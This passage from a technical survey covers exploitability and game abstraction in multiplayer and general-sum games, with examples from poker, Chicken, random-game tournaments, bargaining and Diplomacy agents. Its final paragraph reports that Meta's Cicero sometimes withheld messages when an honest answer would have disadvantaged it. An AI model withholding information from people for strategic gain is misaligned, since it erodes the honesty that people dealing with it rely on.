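The theorem also covers games that are only approximately polymatrix. Suppose a constant-sum polymatrix game with the same n players and strategies matches every payoff of the real game to within δ. Suppose also that its approximate equilibria, up to an error of 2nδ, satisfy the stability condition with γ. Then any strategy that low-regret self-play converges to has a vulnerability of at most

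(n − 1) · γ + 2δ.

The proof adds up the possible losses. In each pair game, an opponent can gain at most γ by changing strategy, and the agent loses whatever that opponent gains. The agent has at most n − 1 such opponents. The agent's training payoff in the approximation can differ from its payoff in the real game by up to δ, and its worst payoff can differ by up to another δ. In the attacking game, n is 3, γ is 1 and δ is 0, so the bound equals player 0's actual loss of 2.

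The coin game is far from polymatrix. When players 1 and 3 both play heads, player 2's switch from heads to tails raises player 1's payoff by 1. If player 3 plays tails instead, the same switch lowers it by 3. In a polymatrix game the two changes would be equal, so any polymatrix approximation must misstate at least one payoff by 1 or more. The bound is then at least 2, no better than what a player who always plays heads can lose.

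Poker is not exactly polymatrix either, but competent players may use only a part of the game that is nearly polymatrix. MacQueen and Wright prove a version of the theorem that needs a good polymatrix approximation only for the strategies that self-play produces, but its guarantee holds only against opponents who also learned through self-play.

They tested this version in three-player Leduc. They produced many strategies by running CFR+ from different starting points, then fitted a polymatrix game to each set of 30. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026. The bounds were between 1.9 and 3.1 times the largest losses they found when strategies from different runs played each other. In every run, CFR+ came within 0.013 of an equilibrium and ordinary CFR came within 0.017. The gain of 0.12 that Abou Risk and Szafron measured therefore does not reflect a basic limit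 of CFR in this game. Both δ and γ were much higher in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which separately trained agents often fail to understand each other.

MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play does well in multiplayer hold'em for the same reason, but the game is too large for them to check. The 16-bucket agents' results fit this idea. These agents won a competition against other programs designed to play well, but lost heavily to two card-blind players, who behaved unlike anything self-play would produce.

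The theorem's guarantee also applies only to the game in which the agent trained. If that game is an abstraction, the bound covers only opponents who are limited to its moves and cannot distinguish the situations it merges. An adversary in the full game does not have these limits, and MacQueen and Wright do not bound the extra loss it could cause.

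## When the players' interests are not opposed

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who wants to win behaves the same way as one who wants to hurt the agent. But two drivers at a junction, or two firms negotiating a contract, can both gain or both lose from the same outcome. With payoffs like these, the usual definition of exploitability corresponds to several different quantities, even with only two players.

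### Hostile and self-interested opponents

Three quantities matter for an agent with a given strategy:

- **Loss to a hostile opponent:** the highest payoff that any strategy could guarantee, minus the lowest payoff that the agent's strategy can get.
- **Loss to a self-interested opponent:** the most that any strategy could earn from an opponent who knows it and picks the reply that is best for the opponent, minus what the agent's strategy earns from such an opponent.
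- **Gain from deviating:** how much more the agent could earn by changing its own strategy while the opponent's stays the same.

In a zero-sum game, the two losses are equal, and the players' total gain from deviating equals their total exploitability. Poker researchers can therefore use a single measure.

Suppose the agent can choose a safe move, which always earns it 3 points, or a risky move, which earns it 4 if the opponent plays L and 0 if the opponent plays R. The opponent earns 1 point from L and 2 from R, whatever the agent does. In a model without R, the risky move earns 4 and the safe one earns 3, so the solver selects the risky move. In the full game, the opponent plays R for the extra point and the agent gets 0. All three quantities are then 3 for the risky move and 0 for the safe one.

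This opponent can hurt the agent without knowing anything about it or intending to, because R is the better move either way. In poker, by contrast, an adversary usually had to learn something about the agent before it could win much.

Suppose the opponent also has a spiteful move, S, which loses it a point. If the opponent plays S, the agent gets −10 for playing safe and 0 for taking the risk. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the opponent's.

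| | L | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | −10, −1 |
| Risky | 4, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, −1 |

A self-interested opponent never plays S, but adding it reverses the worst-case ranking of the agent's two moves.

| Agent's move | Loss to a hostile opponent | Loss to a self-interested opponent | Gain from deviating if the opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, without S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, without S | 3 | 3 | 3 |
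| Safe, with S | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, with S | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A developer who minimised the worst-case loss would choose the risky move and give up 3 points in every game, to guard against a move that a self-interested opponent has no reason to make. The worst-case measure can also understate the danger. If the agent scored −10 against S whichever move it chose, no strategy could guarantee more than −10. Both moves would then have a worst-case loss of 0, although the risky one would still lose 3 points against a self-interested opponent.

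To measure the loss to a self-interested opponent, the developer has to know the opponent's payoffs, which the worst-case measure does not require. Ties between the opponent's replies can also leave the loss undetermined. If L and R both gave the opponent 1, self-interest would not determine whether the risky move earned 4 or 0. This problem does not arise in a zero-sum game, because replies that are worth the same to the opponent are also worth the same to the agent.

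The gain from deviating is the easiest of the three to bound, and it is the only one that Kroer and Sandholm's abstraction bounds limit in general-sum games.

### When a known limitation helps

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The agent's payoff again comes first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
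| Agent drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the agent's developers left swerving out of its model and the other driver knows this, the other driver will swerve, because swerving gets them −1 and driving on gets them −10. The agent then gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. A driver who has both moves is not guaranteed that payoff. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each drives on one time in ten and averages −0.1.

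The agent that cannot swerve loses nothing to a self-interested opponent who knows its strategy, but its loss to a hostile one is 9, because always swerving would have guaranteed −1. Its advantage also disappears if the other driver doesn't know it can't swerve, or if the other driver can't swerve either, so two copies of this agent always crash.

Game theorists study this advantage in leadership games, where one player commits to a strategy and the other replies to it. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) show that, apart from special cases such as ties, the player who commits gets at least as high a payoff as in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. The other player may be worse off than in every Nash equilibrium, and *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives the exact conditions under which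 this happens.

These results assume that the leader commits to the best available strategy. An agent with a simplified model is committed to whatever the model recommends, which may be a poor choice. The agent without R in its model was committed to the risky move, and an opponent who knew that would still have played R. A known limitation helps only if it happens to rule out the moves a clever leader would have given up anyway.

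In a zero-sum game, taking moves away from an agent cannot help it against an opponent who knows its strategy. Such an opponent can always hold the agent to the game value or less, and removing moves never raises the payoff the agent can guarantee. In Chicken, the limitation lowers that guarantee from −1 to −10, but the agent benefits because the other driver wants to avoid a crash. In a zero-sum game, whatever an opponent gains by protecting itself, the agent loses.

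### Simulations with random games

An agent may also face an opponent who relies on a different simplification of the same game. *Selecting Robust Strategies Based on Abstracted Game Models* (Veliz and Kiekintveld, 2015) gives an example in which each player has four moves. Each player reduces the game to two moves per side in its own way, finds the only equilibrium of the smaller game and plays it. Both players then receive −10, the worst outcome in the full game for each of them.

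Playing the equilibrium of a simplified game can leave an agent arbitrarily far below the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. In the safe-or-risky game, the safe move guarantees 3, but the model without R omits the payoff for taking the risk against R. Lowering that payoff from 0 to −1,000 would therefore not change the recommendation to take the risk. Losses can be just as large in zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain, but in a general-sum game both players can suffer them at once.

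Veliz and Kiekintveld then ran tournaments to test which ways of choosing a strategy withstand such errors. They used three classes of random games: zero-sum games, general-sum games, and "logical" games, whose payoffs depend on which logical statements the players' choices make true. They simplified these games in two ways. TopN keeps only the N moves that earn the most against an opponent who plays at random. KMeans groups moves with similar payoffs, averages the payoffs within each group, and has the agent play all the moves in a group equally often.

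The tournaments compared these ways of choosing a strategy in the simplified game:

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Uniform random | Every move equally often |
| Best response to random play | The move that earns the most if the opponent plays at random |
| Nash equilibrium | One equilibrium, with randomisation if necessary |
| Approximate equilibrium | The pair of fixed moves that leaves the players least to gain by deviating |
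| Maxmin | The strategy with the best worst case |
| Fair | The outcome with the most equal payoffs |
| Social | The outcome with the highest total payoff |
| Quantal response | A reply to an opponent who makes mistakes, but fewer when they are costly |
| Cognitive hierarchy | A reply to opponents who think fewer steps ahead |
| Quantal level-k | A combination of the mistakes and the limited thinking ahead |

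Nash equilibrium performed well in zero-sum games but not in the other two classes. No method was best everywhere, but quantal response and the best response to random play were the most robust across all settings, and quantal response was the more consistent of the two. In general-sum games, the social method and the approximate equilibrium also did surprisingly well, particularly with TopN.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Game Theoretic Solutions When Using Abstraction* (Veliz, 2016), a follow-up, reports how much an agent could gain by switching to another of these methods. The full games had 20 moves per player, and KMeans reduced them to as few as three. Agents that played a Nash equilibrium had very little reason to switch in zero-sum games, but their results in general-sum games were mediocre. In general-sum games reduced to five moves per player, agents that used TopN earned more than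 those that used KMeans, whichever solution method they used.

Coordination probably explains this. Two players who both keep the moves with high average payoffs are more likely to end up at an outcome that is good for both. Veliz and Kiekintveld found that agents sometimes even earned higher payoffs with TopN than with the full game. A simplification that both players share can therefore partly substitute for an agreement. An equilibrium strategy may do badly when the other player has solved a different model.

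These tournaments measure performance against a field of other agents, not against an adversary who looks for weaknesses. Veliz and Kiekintveld also examined exploitability, but almost every method was highly exploitable in the worst case, so this measure hardly distinguished between them. Games with random payoffs also lack much of the structure that developers use in real games. In *Selecting Robust Strategies when Players do not Know Exactly What Game They are Playing*, Veliz (2021) extended the work to more than a dozen published abstraction techniques and developed new agents that are more robust to errors in the model. But research on abstraction still concentrates on the zero-sum case, as in Li and Huang's 2026 work with language models.

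### Threats in a bargaining game

The choice of equilibrium also matters when an agent learns in a full simulator and uses a simplified model only to decide what to train against. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, study such a method. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve a small model of the game.
2. In the full simulator, train a neural network for each player to respond to that solution.
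3. Add the new responses to the model as moves at a limited number of information sets, M.

The main test is a bargaining game in which two players divide five to seven items of three types. The whole set is worth 10 to each player, but they may value the types differently, and neither knows the other's valuation. Each player has a private outside offer to take if the talks fail, and can reveal whether it is high or low. The talks last at most five rounds, and delay slightly reduces the payoffs.

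Some equilibria of such games depend on threats that a player would not want to carry out. Suppose player 1 can propose to split 10 points 5–5 or 8–2, and both get nothing if player 2 refuses. If player 2 plans to refuse 8–2, player 1 does best to offer 5–5. This is a Nash equilibrium because player 2 never has to carry out the threat. But if player 1 did offer 8–2, player 2 would get two points by accepting and nothing by refusing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring equilibrium play in every part of the game that can stand as a game of its own. An agent that has learned the threat will refuse 8–2 from any opponent, even one who doesn't know about the threat, and both will get nothing.

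Konicki and colleagues trained new responses against either an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the model or a subgame-perfect one. After each round of training, they solved the model again and measured the solution's regret, the sum of what both players could gain by deviating from it in the full game. With M set to 4 or 8, training against subgame-perfect equilibria brought regret close to zero faster. The advantage was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons they report for these settings, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.021. Results for smaller and larger M were less consistent.

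They suggest that equilibria with empty threats may be particularly exploitable in the full game, but they present this as an intuition that needs further work. Their measure also covers only what each player could gain by changing its own strategy, not how much the other player would lose. In bargaining, a change by one player may benefit both.

A more detailed model was not always better here either. The method did best with M at 4 or 8 and worse at 16. Konicki and colleagues explain that a larger M broadens the model's coverage sooner but spreads the same number of simulations over more branches, which makes the payoff estimates less accurate. In a second game, with three rounds that each begin with a chance event, the models that left out the chance events in the last one or two rounds tended to do best.

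### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies even though only one player can win. In the experiments below, the seven players' scores add up to 100%, so an equal share is 14.3%. The players cannot all gain at once, but any two can gain together at the others' expense. The experiments use the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk.

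*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced an agent called SearchBot. Its blueprint strategy imitates human play from 46,148 online games. Before each turn, SearchBot sets up a small game in which each player has only the actions that are most likely under the blueprint, usually five for each unit the player controls. It assumes that everyone will follow the blueprint after this turn. Its search came close to an equilibrium of these small games.

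To test the agent in the full game, Gray and colleagues trained a single exploiter to play against six copies of it. SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, which is too slow for this kind of training, so they used a faster network that imitates it. The exploiter scored at least 42% against the imitation and at least 54% against the blueprint.

These figures describe the exploiter's gain, which is much larger than any one agent's loss. If the exploiter scores 42%, the six copies share the other 58% and average 9.7% each, 4.6 percentage points below an equal share.

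Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. In 35 games against six copies of each program, the experts scored 39.1% against an older program called DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. Gray and colleagues conclude that expert humans cannot exploit SearchBot, and that it is almost certainly far less exploitable than its imitation. The second conclusion is plausible because the imitation is a weaker player, but the researchers did not train an exploiter against SearchBot itself. Thirty-five games also gave the experts little time to find an unusual strategy like the one a trained adversary found in Go.

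A low score for the exploiter would not prove that an agent plays well. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes agents that all follow prearranged moves and unite against any player who deviates. A lone exploiter gains nothing against such a group, but its members may be weak when they play with others.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play. In a two-player, zero-sum version of the game between France and Austria, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. A trained exploiter still won 90.5% of its games against DORA. When DORA searched for additional moves during play, the exploiter's win rate fell to 85.8%, so some of the weakness came from good moves that DORA's network had not proposed.

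DORA did badly in seven-player games against opponents that were not trying to exploit it. The table shows the average score of one agent against six copies of another.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent trained from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
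| Agent trained from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The paper suggests that each training run settled on a different equilibrium. An order to support an attack works only if it exactly matches the attack, so players with different habits fail to help each other. DORA's two runs used the same method and the same full rules, so their poor results together cannot be due to a simplified model. To measure how much a simplification harms an agent's play in a game like this, a researcher would need to compare that agent with others trained separately in the full game.

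*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two later programs from Meta from the perspective of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop one of them. Diplodocus plays without talking, and Zijlstra repeatedly saw it succeed with strategies that experienced players would usually avoid. Cicero negotiates in ordinary language. Its developers trained it not to communicate false plans, but it sometimes withheld messages when an honest answer would have put it at a disadvantage. A reputation for not lying could help Cicero in the same way as being unable to swerve, because other players could rely on its proposals. But an opponent who knew that it withheld such messages could draw conclusions from its silence. Zijlstra's observations do not show which effect is larger.
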